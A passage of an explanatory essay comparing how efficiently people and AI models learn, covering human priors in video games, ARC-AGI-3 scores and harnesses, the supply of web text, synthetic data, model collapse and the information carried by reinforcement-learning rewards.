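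The ratio of size to data differs so much between the brain and Chinchilla that these doubts hardly affect the comparison. A person has about 750,000 synapses for every token of language they have heard or read by adulthood, whereas Chinchilla has one parameter for every 20 training tokens. Even if one parameter were worth 1,000 synapses, the brain would have about 15,000 times as many parameters per token as Chinchilla.

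If the scaling law held in that range, size alone still wouldn't explain human learning, because even an infinitely large model would still need about a seventh of the data. Byrnes concedes that the brain could coherently be seen as an enormous language model, but he thinks this view is wrong. He notes that people keep learning throughout their lives and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

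### Taking familiar knowledge away

Experiments can also make the comparison fairer by keeping people from using what they already know. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) designed a game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and monsters. They then made versions with a different appearance or different controls but the same shortest route. They recruited 120 new players for each version and did not tell them the goal.

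| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks solid, and platforms and ladders all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
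| Plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues masked | 20 | 40 |

General assumptions mattered more than specific facts. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were, or when similar things looked different, than when they couldn't recognize a key. When all the cues were masked, they moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

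Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a program on a simpler game. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish the normal version and about 6,500 to finish it without the helpful appearances. A reinforcement learning program rewarded for curiosity needed about 4 million actions for either version, so people's advantage fell from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. In the larger game, masking everything slowed people by a factor of 11. A similar slowdown in the simpler game would have left them about 120 times more efficient than the program.

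Prior knowledge thus explains a substantial part of the gap in this experiment, but a large part remains. Some of that is also due to prior knowledge, because the players could still use their eyesight, their practice with keyboards and their expectation that things fall. The program is also from 2017, and later ones learn much faster. EfficientZero V2 (2024) beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play. It did worst at games that require long exploration, scoring about 100 in Private Eye, where people score about 70,000.

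The opposite experiment is to give the machine some of what people know. In 2021, researchers built a program with built-in knowledge of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people do. This suggests that ordinary learning methods can be efficient when they start from good assumptions. But people wrote those assumptions into the program, so the result doesn't show how a general system would acquire them.

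### Learning to drive

Patel argues that people learn to drive from much less experience than AI systems do, even counting childhood. He estimates that a teenager's 16 years of physical experience and 20 hours of driving practice are together 3 to 4 orders of magnitude less than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

Published mileages put Tesla in Patel's range, but not Waymo. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 80,000 hours, about 80 times less than Waymo's total and 4,000 times less than Tesla's. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and neither company necessarily learns from every mile its cars drive. Both also want cars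 that crash less often than teenagers do.

Byrnes agrees that comparing driving lessons alone with a car company's data is unfair. But he argues that no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of a childhood. In reply, a defender of present methods gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of continuous driving is almost 900 times as much practice as a teenager gets, but less than the teenager's total experience. The defender also concedes that some algorithmic ideas are still missing.

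### Adding one skill to a trained model

Most of these objections concern learning from scratch, but Patel's strongest argument is about learning new skills afterwards. If a model's trillions of tokens only make up for evolution and childhood, a trained model should be in much the same position as an educated adult, who doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. Patel says that models still need something like those 100 professors for each new skill. If so, inherited knowledge and a childhood of sights and sounds don't explain the whole difference between models and people, although the brain's size still might.

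Nobody seems to have measured this gap directly. The number of experts that laboratories hire is a poor guide to its size, because a company that sells a skill to millions of users wants it to work in unusual cases, and may buy more examples than the model needs to match one competent person. A wasteful procedure can also greatly inflate the amount of data used, as Kim and colleagues' 17.5-fold saving on mathematics shows.

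The available comparisons favour people, but each has a flaw. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, according to Patel, while models trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with robots. But those models may lack the general experience of movement that people have. In the BabyLM competition, models train on up to 10,000 examples of each language-understanding task and still score below people, who can usually do the task after a short explanation. These models are tiny, though, and their general training is far more limited than a commercial model's.

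Researchers could compare human and model learning directly by giving programmers and a trained model the manual for a newly invented programming language and the same exercises, then counting how many exercises each needed before solving, say, 90% of new problems. They would test the model once with the manual and exercises in its input, and once after training it further on that material and removing it from the input. If the model needed no more exercises than the programmers in the first test but thousands more in the second, that would show that it can work out a new language about as well as they can but has trouble storing new knowledge permanently. Puzzle tests such as ARC, which give people and models the same few examples of an unfamiliar rule, already measure something close to the first test.

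## Learning an unfamiliar task from little experience

Models look most sample-efficient after training, when they learn a task from the text they are given. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its manual once. In toy problems with a known best answer, even small transformers use their context almost optimally. Games with unknown rules are a harder test of this ability, and models' scores on one set of them rose greatly during 2026.

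### How in-context learning works

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares the current token with earlier ones and brings in information from those that seem relevant. Suppose the input pairs the made-up word "dax" with "red" and "wug" with "blue", and then "dax" appears again. Attention can find the earlier "dax" and retrieve the word that followed it, which makes "red" the likely next token. By combining many such steps, a model can also work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case.

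The parameters stay the same throughout. Training gave the model the ability to use earlier text, but what it learns about "dax" exists only in temporary numbers calculated from the input. The software eventually discards those numbers, so a new session starts without them. A person who works out a card game one evening can still play it the following week, whereas the model has to read or work out the rules again. Developers can save notes from the session and add them to later input, but this preserves only what the notes record.

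### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what the learner already knew, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from earlier ones. By this definition, a child who plays chess passably after ten games may be more intelligent than a program that plays superbly after millions.

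Chollet based a series of tests, ARC-AGI, on this idea, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs them. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

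The third version, described in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers assumed only basic knowledge that people acquire very early, for example that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and pictures of recognizable objects such as keys, so that players couldn't rely on the specific knowledge that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' game.

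The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. If people need h actions to complete a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a limited bonus for beating the human figure. An AI that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as people, would score 6.7%.

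*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two differ slightly, because a player also uses actions to carry out a solution after working out the rules. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason as long as its budget allows before each move.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two finished it, so the claim that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. For each level, h is roughly the median among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. Players earned $5 for each game they finished in a 90-minute session, so they had more reason to save time than actions.

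### The scores and the two harnesses

The table shows results on private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from a revised version of the technical report. In the original version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human figure at that time came from the second-best of the ten players, a stricter standard than the present one.

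A harness is the program that connects a model to the game. It sends the model each new grid, carries out the action the model chooses and determines what else the model sees. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward visible notes that it chooses, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning between turns. When the conversation grows too long, it also uses compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary.

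OpenAI had tested these two changes in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to interpret the game again from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which left room for only about 40 grids of 4,096 cells each. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many tokens.

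The parameters were identical in both tests, so this is an unusually clear case of a model losing what it has learned when it loses its context. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score and used only the public games, which are easier than the private ones. But ARC Prize also found a large difference between the harnesses when it tested Astra itself. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. It presumably had little private reasoning to keep at that setting, so better management of the game's history must explain much of the difference.

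Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledges that different settings can make comparisons between companies uneven, but considers this acceptable if everyone reports settings and costs clearly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

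Astra also needed less experience than most of the people who finished the same levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could complete the games.

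Astra needed a lot of computing to reach this efficiency. At its highest reasoning setting, it cost about $17,300 to run on the 55 private games with the Provider Adapter, or about $315 a game. Paying the human players cost about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

### Seeing the puzzle

One objection to the earlier ARC puzzles is that they test vision as much as reasoning. A person sees a grid as a picture and notices at once that a shape is symmetrical or that a line has a gap. A language model that receives the grid as rows of numbers has to work this out from the numbers' positions. People's advantage may therefore come partly from eyesight and visual experience, rather than from a better way of learning rules. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) states this objection in its title.

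*DiG-bench* (2026) tested the same possibility for the newer games. It recreated five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text games with similar logic, using short strings of characters instead of grids. On these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than the models, which suggests that much of people's original advantage came from seeing the grid. But some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so the text versions couldn't copy their logic exactly. Rewriting a picture as text also makes a game harder for people, so the result doesn't show that models would match them on a game that suited both.

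*ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was not what held models back. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University, though it received the grids in the same format both times. This shows that the model could get the information it needed from the grids. However, the Duke harness let the model run programs on its record of the game, and those programs may have partly substituted for visual perception.

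### Practice on similar games

A model that has practised on thousands of similar games needs less experience to learn the next one. A laboratory can easily provide such practice for ARC's earlier puzzles by having a model invent and solve puzzles, checking the answers with a program, and training the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that type would still be unfamiliar to the model.

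The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not laboratories intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC uses those numbers for those colours, but the instructions hadn't mentioned ARC or its colour code. The model had evidently seen ARC material before, though we can't tell from this how much that exposure helped.

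The foundation tried to make ARC-AGI-3 harder to prepare for. It published 25 games and kept 110 private, with mostly different mechanics. The designers also compared programs that solved the games, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. Skill at particular games can fail to transfer. With the Duke harness that worked so well on one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on another.

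These precautions keep laboratories from training on the private games, but not from making similar ones. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public and has not explained the model's improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

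Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that a weak result on one unusual game could be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower overall score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, although by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The evidence so far suggests both a general improvement and an extra gain on the best-known kind of test. Astra came out later, so it raises the same question of how much of its score reflects general improvement.

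A model with prior practice may still learn efficiently, since many of the human testers had presumably played video games too. It matters more whether the practice helps with other kinds of task. If a model learns new grid games quickly only because its developers provided thousands of others, they would have to provide similar practice for every other kind of task. Amodei's hope that training on many tasks produces general ability looks more plausible if the practice teaches the model to explore, form hypotheses and test them in any setting.

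### Practice inside a world model

Astra described each game in its notes, listing objects, rules and planned moves in a shorthand it made up as it played. Other researchers train agents to store such a model of the game in their parameters, where it remains after play stops.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues described in 2024, learns to compress each screen of a video game into a short internal summary and to predict how each possible action will change that summary. Before moving, it picks several candidate actions, predicts what would follow, drops the weaker candidates and examines the others further. It also learns again from old recordings of its play, using its latest predictions. It therefore learns far more from each real move than an agent that learns only from the score.

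It played each of 26 Atari games for two hours, or 100,000 actions. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its median score was 1.29, and it beat the human score on 15 games. Its mean score of 2.43 is less informative because a few very high scores can raise it.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft from recordings alone. They first trained a large video model on about 2,500 hours of people playing the game, in which players gather materials and make tools. The model predicts the next picture from the current one and a mouse or keyboard action. The agent then practised entirely inside these predictions, with rewards based on events marked in the recordings. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of actions in the right sequence, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent able to do it without practising in the real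 game.

Dreamer 4 also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included recorded key presses and mouse movements, so the rest could be plain video. This matters for robots because videos of people working are much easier to find than recordings of the exact commands a robot would need. But 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time play, and it came from people who could already play. Dreamer 4 therefore shows how to avoid live practice, but it doesn't show how to learn Minecraft from as little experience as a person needs.

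Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts as practice. His example is AlphaZero, which learned from 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the other 39,999,900 internally, Byrnes would still consider all 40 million essential to understanding how it learns. A person's imagined attempts, like replayed memories, take time that could have gone to real experience.

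Byrnes finds it implausible that people rehearse unconsciously and much faster than real time, which is one possible reply to his objection. The objection matters most when comparing how people and machines learn. It matters much less to a company with expensive robots or few real attempts, because imagined attempts use only computing and break nothing. ARC-AGI-3 also distinguishes real attempts from imagined ones, since it doesn't count the moves a model tries out in its reasoning. In a separate test that let Astra run code, it wrote programs for a maze game to model the moving guards and search for a safe route, so it could check many possible moves without taking an action.

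### Lasting skills in open settings

These results weaken the claim that current methods can't learn unfamiliar things from little experience. Within six months, leading models went from failing nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games to finishing almost all of them in fewer actions than most people who completed them. People who think models need a different way of learning can still point out that the models learned each game only in context. Patel's complaint is about how much it takes to add a lasting skill, which ARC-AGI-3 does not measure.

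No system described here both learns new tasks quickly and keeps what it learns as a general skill. EfficientZero V2 stores what it learns in its parameters, but it trains separately for each game. Astra can take on one new game after another, but playing does not change its parameters. It could save its notes for another session, which may be enough for a puzzle whose rules fit on a page. Notes would probably work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging whether a customer is about to leave or steering a robot's hand.

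The games are also much simpler than most work. ARC Prize stresses that they have fixed rules and clear endings, and does not claim that Astra's score means it is as generally intelligent as a person. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and a player can restart the level after a mistake, unlike someone working on an election or a court case. Such work also requires people to keep revising what they have learned, which games with fixed rules hardly test.

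## Whether generated data and trial and error can replace human text

The models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing before they saw their first game. Laboratories may soon use up the public supply of such text. The two main substitutes are synthetic data, which models or programs produce, and reinforcement learning.

### How much public text there is

The best-known estimate of how much text is on the indexed web comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). It multiplies the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, by the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes. At four bytes per token, that makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

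Much of this text is repetitive or badly written. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of it without making their models worse, which leaves 50 to 200 trillion tokens at the median. They then raised the figure to an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, because training on good text several times can improve a model. The estimate therefore already includes some of the benefit of repeating text.

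The stock of web text grows much more slowly than the demand for it. Kim and colleagues cite figures showing that web text grows 3% a year while training computing grows fourfold. At those rates, a year's growth in supply covers about 16 days' growth in demand. Villalobos and colleagues put the growth of the stock at 0% to 10% a year, but even 10% would cover only 50 days.

They expected a single training run to need the whole stock by 2028, with an 80% chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032. That forecast assumes compute-optimal training. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter, the date would move to 2027, and with 100 times as many it would have been 2025. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), is less exact. It puts the stock at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and concludes that leading training runs could use all of it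 before 2030.

An earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than collections of books and scientific papers, and that repeating text during training did little harm. Those findings moved the predicted date four years later, and another such finding could move it again.

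New sources of human text would help only modestly. Private messages and closed social media platforms could bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Using the messages would also violate their writers' privacy. Paying people to write would add text more slowly. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Images and video might expand the stock tenfold or more, according to Epoch AI, but nobody knows how much text a second of video could replace in training.

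Languages other than English will reach the limit sooner. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content. If the same share applied to the 510 trillion tokens, there would be less than 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering, under half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. A model can learn mathematics from English text, so the shortage matters most for knowledge written mainly in Chinese. The Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national datasets for AI.

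### What a model can add by writing

Models can easily write enough text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model's writing can contain only information the model already has.

Suppose the training text never mentions who won a chess match in 1931, and the model gives each player an even chance. If it writes a thousand articles about the match, about half will name one player as the winner and half the other. A new model trained on these articles will still give each player an even chance. In general, if generated text depends on the world only through the model, and the model depends on the world only through its training text, the generated text can't contain more information about the world than the training text did. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Generated text can also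 mislead the new model. If the first model gives one player a slightly higher probability and always names that player as the winner, the new model will learn a guess as a certainty.

Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that a model can teach another model what summaries, or questions with answers, look like by generating endless examples of them. However, she argues that the facts in those examples have to keep coming from people.

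The inequality describes what a reasoner with unlimited time could work out, but real models have limits. One page might say that Anna is Ben's mother, and another that Ben is Clara's father. Together they imply that Anna is Clara's grandmother, but a model trained on the two pages months apart may never have connected them. If developers have a model reason through such pairs and write down its conclusions, the next model can learn those conclusions directly. The new text adds no information about the family, but the next model doesn't have to work out the relationship itself.

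Rewriting text may also help a model remember facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached their full capacity for storing facts only after training on each one about 1,000 times, but many facts appear on only a few web pages. A model can restate such a fact in many ways, and training on these versions might work better than repeating one sentence.

Both uses require the model that writes the text to stay close to its source, because otherwise the next model learns its mistakes as facts. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a system that trains the writing model to produce text that is informative and faithful to a human document. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining also relies on a source, since it writes new documents from related human ones.

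A check from outside the model can add information that the training text lacked. Suppose one in 1,000 of the programs a model writes passes a set of tests, and developers keep only those that pass. Each program they keep adds log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits that the model did not have, because it was selected from about 1,000 attempts. Proof checkers and the rules of a game can add information in the same way. Villalobos and colleagues give the example of AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

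Many kinds of writing have no such check, but Epoch AI suggests that existing models could judge them. A judging model may catch a writing model's mistakes, since checking is often easier than writing. But if it learned from the same text, it can't supply facts missing from that text, such as who won the chess match. Someone has to look in an archive, run an experiment or ask a customer. A model can't supply such facts on its own, but instruments and running programs can, as well as people, so Rogers's claim is slightly too strong.

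### Model collapse

Models can also lose information if they learn from generated text over several generations. Shumailov and colleagues called this "model collapse" in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They found that each model's output became more uniform and less realistic than the previous model's, until it stopped making sense.

When models are trained on text generated by earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a folk remedy, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes 10,000 documents to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the remedy, in which case the successor can't pass it on. After five generations, the chance that the remedy has vanished is about 73% through sampling chance alone. Real models also make errors, which accumulate too.

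The usual reply is that developers can keep the human text. If every generation also learns from the original 10,000 documents, the remedy comes back each time. Villalobos and colleagues cite several experiments, including some by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and some by Shumailov's own team, in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the damage. They say mixing helps to some extent, but they also cite findings that repeated training on synthetic text brings diminishing or even negative returns. Mixing preserves what people have already written, but it doesn't make synthetic text as useful as new human text.

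The public web is a harder case because developers can't always tell which pages a model wrote. They can keep text collected before chatbots became common, but that text contains nothing about later events.

Epoch AI reports a wide belief that the latest leading models use synthetic data heavily. It cites an estimate that, for DeepSeek's R1, tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers led to trillions of tokens of generated attempts, at least a 10,000-fold expansion. Training on generated data at that scale evidently doesn't always cause collapse. But this was reinforcement learning with an outside check, and it started from a model that had already learned from human text. The evidence is weaker for the main training phase, where synthetic data has not yet proved a full substitute for human data, according to The Living Library's summary of Stanford University's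 annual AI Index report. Developers of some of the largest models don't even publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders can't tell how much of the text came from other models.

### How little a score teaches

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making synthetic data, because the model learns from its own attempts when they pass a check. This gets around the shortage of text, but the model learns very little from each attempt.

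If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the result of one attempt carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A result teaches most when it is hardest to predict. The table compares this with what the model would learn from seeing the right answer, assuming that only one answer is right.

| Chance of success | One pass-or-fail score, at most | Seeing the right answer |
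|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 10 bits |
| 0.001% | 0.00018 bits | 16.6 bits |

If a model succeeds at a task 0.1% of the time, a batch of 100 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no success. Every attempt then gets the same score, so a method that learns by comparing good attempts with bad ones learns nothing. The model also learns little when its success rate is near 100%, because it was already almost sure to pass. A program that plays a game against a copy of itself avoids both problems, because an equal opponent keeps its chance of winning near 50%.

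Attempts are also long, and a model may write 50,000 tokens before it gets a score that carries at most one bit of information. As a rough comparison, the corrected scaling law puts Chinchilla's loss 0.156 nats per token above the floor, or about 0.23 bits. By that measure, 50,000 tokens of ordinary text still contain around 11,000 bits of pattern that the model has not learned.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author calls speculative, tries to explain why reinforcement learning works despite arguments like the one above, which it credits to Toby Ord and Patel. Those arguments imply that such training should hardly change a model, but in practice it often produces large gains within a few hundred updates, and sometimes within ten. If each of those ten updates used 1,000 attempts, the scores would contain at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25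 kilobytes.

The essay argues that the few bits in a score are useful because they all concern whether the model completed the task. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict every token, including countless details that don't affect success, and this noise can drown out the useful part of the signal. As support, the essay compares reinforcement learning with ordinary training on the model's own successful attempts. The second method gets a signal from every token, so by a simple count of bits it should do much better, but in practice it does worse. The essay gives no measurements for this, and other differences might contribute, for example that reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts.

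According to the essay, reinforcement learning provides so little information that it can move a model only a short way from where it starts, though in a precise direction. Learning English this way would be hopeless. The same limit would explain why earlier programs that learned video games from scores alone needed so many attempts. They had to learn everything from the scores, including how to see, while a language model already has most of what it needs. On this account, reinforcement learning adds to what models learn from human text but can't replace that text.

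### New abilities or more reliable ones

If scores carry so little information, reinforcement learning might only make a model more consistent at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They gave each model many tries at each problem and measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is right.

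The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them on every test when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics and science problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 tries. As training went on, the score with one try kept rising while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell.

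Training can raise a model's average success rate with one try while lowering it with many tries. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. With 256 tries, it has a 92% chance of solving each one. If training raises its one-try success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, its average success rate rises from 1% to 45% with one try, but drops from 92% to 50% with 256 tries.

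Yue and colleagues also checked whether the original models' success in mathematics came from lucky guesses, by reading the reasoning on the hardest problems. In one set, the original model had solved 25 problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them at least one answer had correct reasoning. The trained model's figure was 23 of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern as the mathematics results, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

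They conclude that the reasoning in the trained models was already present in the originals. But with distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, the model could solve problems it couldn't solve before. This fits the information argument, because a written solution contains far more information than a score and comes from outside the model.

The result is good evidence about the training Yue and colleagues examined, but that training was modest. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, and one of the programming models practised on 12,000 problems for 832 updates. They call for longer training, better exploration and tasks in which a model interacts with its surroundings over many turns. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for training with a curriculum, which usually means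 moving from easier tasks to harder ones. The arithmetic above shows why this could work. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, practising on it directly is almost useless. If easier problems first raise that rate to 1%, the model learns about 450 times as much from each score on the hard problem.

On long tasks, it is also hard to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable one. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will finish the task about once in a million tries, too rarely for any practical number of tries to reveal. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will finish 36% of the time. It can now do a task that it effectively couldn't do before, even though it could already do each step some of the time. Yue and colleagues mostly tested single problems, so their results provide little evidence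 about this kind of gain.

Laboratories have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes the major recent gains in ability to it. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the essayist.) If Kourabi and Patel are right, the method is very valuable to the companies that sell the models, whichever kind of improvement it brings. But Yue and colleagues would also predict higher scores with one try. To settle the matter, researchers would have to give the original version of a leading model hundreds of tries at the tasks that only the trained version seems able to do.

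### The market for expert work

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from, and ordinary web text contains few examples of someone working through a long task step by step. Laboratories therefore buy demonstrations from people, and developers often train a model on them before scoring its attempts. If demonstrations raise the success rate from one in 100,000 to one in ten, each later score provides about 2,600 times as much information.

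In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes very specific job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and management consultants to write template market research. He says the companies that supply this work earn billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions.

He takes this as a sign that skills transfer poorly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reaches a similar view by examining the training method. Training a model on a score for one kind of task improves its performance on that task, but has little effect on others or makes it slightly worse at them. Ordinary training appears to generalize further, but the essay attributes this to the enormous range of tasks implicit in human text. According to the essay, the laboratories apparently plan to cover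 every valuable task with human examples, show models so many examples of people exploring that they learn to explore, or do both.

In the online discussion of *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, one participant compares the market to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers hand-coded specialists' rules. Today's experts supply worked examples instead. The participant now expects human-level AI slightly later, because a system that needs so much careful instruction seems to lack the core of human learning. A more optimistic view in the same discussion is that laboratories ran short of good web text some time ago and progress continued because they paid for better data.

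The market is weaker evidence about transfer than it looks, because laboratories are buying both demonstrations and grading guides. Demonstrations show a model how to do a task, and the need for many of them does suggest poor transfer. But experts also write grading guides for work that no program can check. Even a model that transferred its skills perfectly would need someone to define a good securities filing, just as a talented new lawyer would. Job listings and revenue don't show how much of the demand is for each. A better test would be whether a model needs fewer demonstrations for its hundredth office skill than it needed for its tenth. Needing far fewer would support Amodei's expectation that training on many tasks produces general ability, while needing just as many would support Patel.

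## Whether models produce ideas that their data does not contain

A model that trains on its own checked attempts can learn things that its training text doesn't state. It is harder to say whether any of these are new ideas, partly because people use "new" and "creative" in several senses.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new to everyone or only to the person who has it, as when a pupil works out Pythagoras's theorem alone. A model's training text contains many proofs of that theorem, so producing another would be little evidence that the model can invent. Claims that models are creative therefore usually concern ideas that nobody had published.

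Boden described three ways of reaching such an idea:

- Combination joins familiar ideas that people don't usually connect, as in a poetic image or a scientific analogy.
- Exploration finds something new within an accepted style or set of rules, such as a new chess opening.
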